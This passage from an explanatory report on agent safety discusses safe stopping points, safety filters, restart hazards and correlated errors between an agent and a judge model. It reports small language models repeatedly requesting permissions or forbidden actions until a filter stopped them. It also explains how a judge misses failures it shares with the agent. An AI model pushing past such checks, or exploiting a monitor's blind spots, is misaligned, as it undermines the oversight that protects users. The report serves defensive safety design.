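| Deleted a file | Restore a backup, if one exists | Any later changes are lost |
| Made a payment | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse |

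A developer can arrange a task so that most stopping points are harmless. For example, an agent moving a meeting should check for clashes, prepare every email and get the user's approval before it changes the calendar. It then moves the meeting, confirms the change and immediately sends the emails. This shortens the dangerous part of the run to a few steps but doesn't eliminate it.

A safety filter can make the agent finish the emails before it stops if the developer adds "someone is owed an email" to the list of facts and removes halting from the safe options while that fact is true. Baheri and Wei's guarantee would need some changes, because it relies on halting being safe in every state. The new safe set would contain the states from which the agent can still reach a harmless stopping point.

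A pause is also safe only for a limited time. If the monitor pauses the agent at 11:50 and the user replies at 12:15, the noon meeting has already begun without Bob. Each pause therefore needs a default action in case nobody answers in time.

Restarting a stopped agent creates another hazard. Suppose an agent issues a refund, but the connection fails and a monitor stops the agent before it receives the confirmation. When the agent resumes, it may issue the refund again. *LEANGUARD* allows a policy to depend on whether the agent has already attempted an operation, which could prevent the second refund if the record of the first attempt is kept after the stop.

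A milder option is to block one action and let the agent try again. Baheri and Wei did this with the language models, and ended a run only after four refusals in a row. One 3-billion-parameter model kept requesting extra permissions before it had confirmation. It completed 3% of its tasks without the filter and 39% with it, because a refusal often made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped. Ending the run at the first refusal would have prevented those successes. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated the forbidden request in every run until the filter ended it.

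### Adding a check that fails differently

Engineers often combine components so that one can catch the other's errors. For example, glare can blind a camera without affecting radar. Salay and colleagues mention combining several perception components as a way to reduce dangerous misperceptions. The benefit depends on the components rarely failing together.

Suppose the calendar agent misreads 2% of listings, a judge model misreads 2% of the same listings, and a bad email goes out only when both do. If each misreads a share p of listings and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

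P(both misread) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both misread, per 10,000 listings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 1 | 200 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes a joint error six times as likely as it would be with no correlation, though a correlation that small would look negligible in many studies. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge misses about half of the agent's mistakes, even though it reads 98% of all listings correctly.

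An agent and a judge built on similar models could easily make correlated errors, because they may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data and they usually read the same context. Even a judge built on an unrelated model will probably be misled if the calendar shows the wrong time, just as fog can impair two cameras at once.

The correlation of 0.41 between two judges of false successes doesn't show how often a judge shares the agent's errors. Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because the same model acts as agent and predictor in their main tests. When they kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, the result was broadly the same: blocking improved safety but reduced task completion, while optional advice made safety worse. Changing the predictor therefore did not remove the trade-off, but these overall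 scores can't show whether the agent and predictor erred on the same actions.

Lin and colleagues' data also provide weak evidence of shared weaknesses. Some prompts led all four models to act unsafely in the usual test, although the models came from two families. But the researchers selected some prompts because the models agreed on them and others because the models differed, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how correlated the models' failures are. Some prompts may also be hard for any model.

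To measure how far a judge's errors correlate with the agent's, a developer could collect mistakes the agent made in live runs and show them to two judges, one built on the same model and one on an unrelated model, then compare how many each judge misses. Planted faults are a poor substitute, because the judge might easily notice a fault that the agent would never have made.

Until someone has measured this for a particular pair, a check that uses different information is probably a better choice than a second model with the same context. For example, after an agent moves a meeting, a short program could reread the calendar and compare the time with what the user approved. A persuasive sentence in the context can't affect that comparison, and the program will detect a rejected update even if both models report that the update worked.

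### How far each idea transfers

| Idea | What it needs | Do agents supply it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards as patterns over a sequence | Scenario rates that barely depend on the component under test | Only if the analyst defines scenarios by users' requests and other things the agent doesn't choose | The product is exact, but agents have no counterpart to the crash typology of Najm and colleagues |
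| Simulation and search | Realistic tools and people, and an environment that testers can restore | Often for software, much less for people | Lin and colleagues found unsafe runs that the usual test missed |
| Safety filters | A description of the state and a way to predict how it changes | For narrow tasks in which a few facts or a good simulator are enough | Good results in small tests by Pandya and colleagues and Baheri and Wei, mixed results for language-model predictors in Zhao and colleagues |
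| Safe stops | A harmless state that the system can reach in time | Usually, but not between linked actions or close to a deadline | Blocking and retrying preserved some tasks in Baheri and Wei's sandbox, which assumed that stopping was safe |
| Redundancy | Errors that seldom coincide | Doubtful for similar models with the same context, more likely for code that reads fresh data | Indirect, since overall scores don't show whether agent and judge make the same mistakes |
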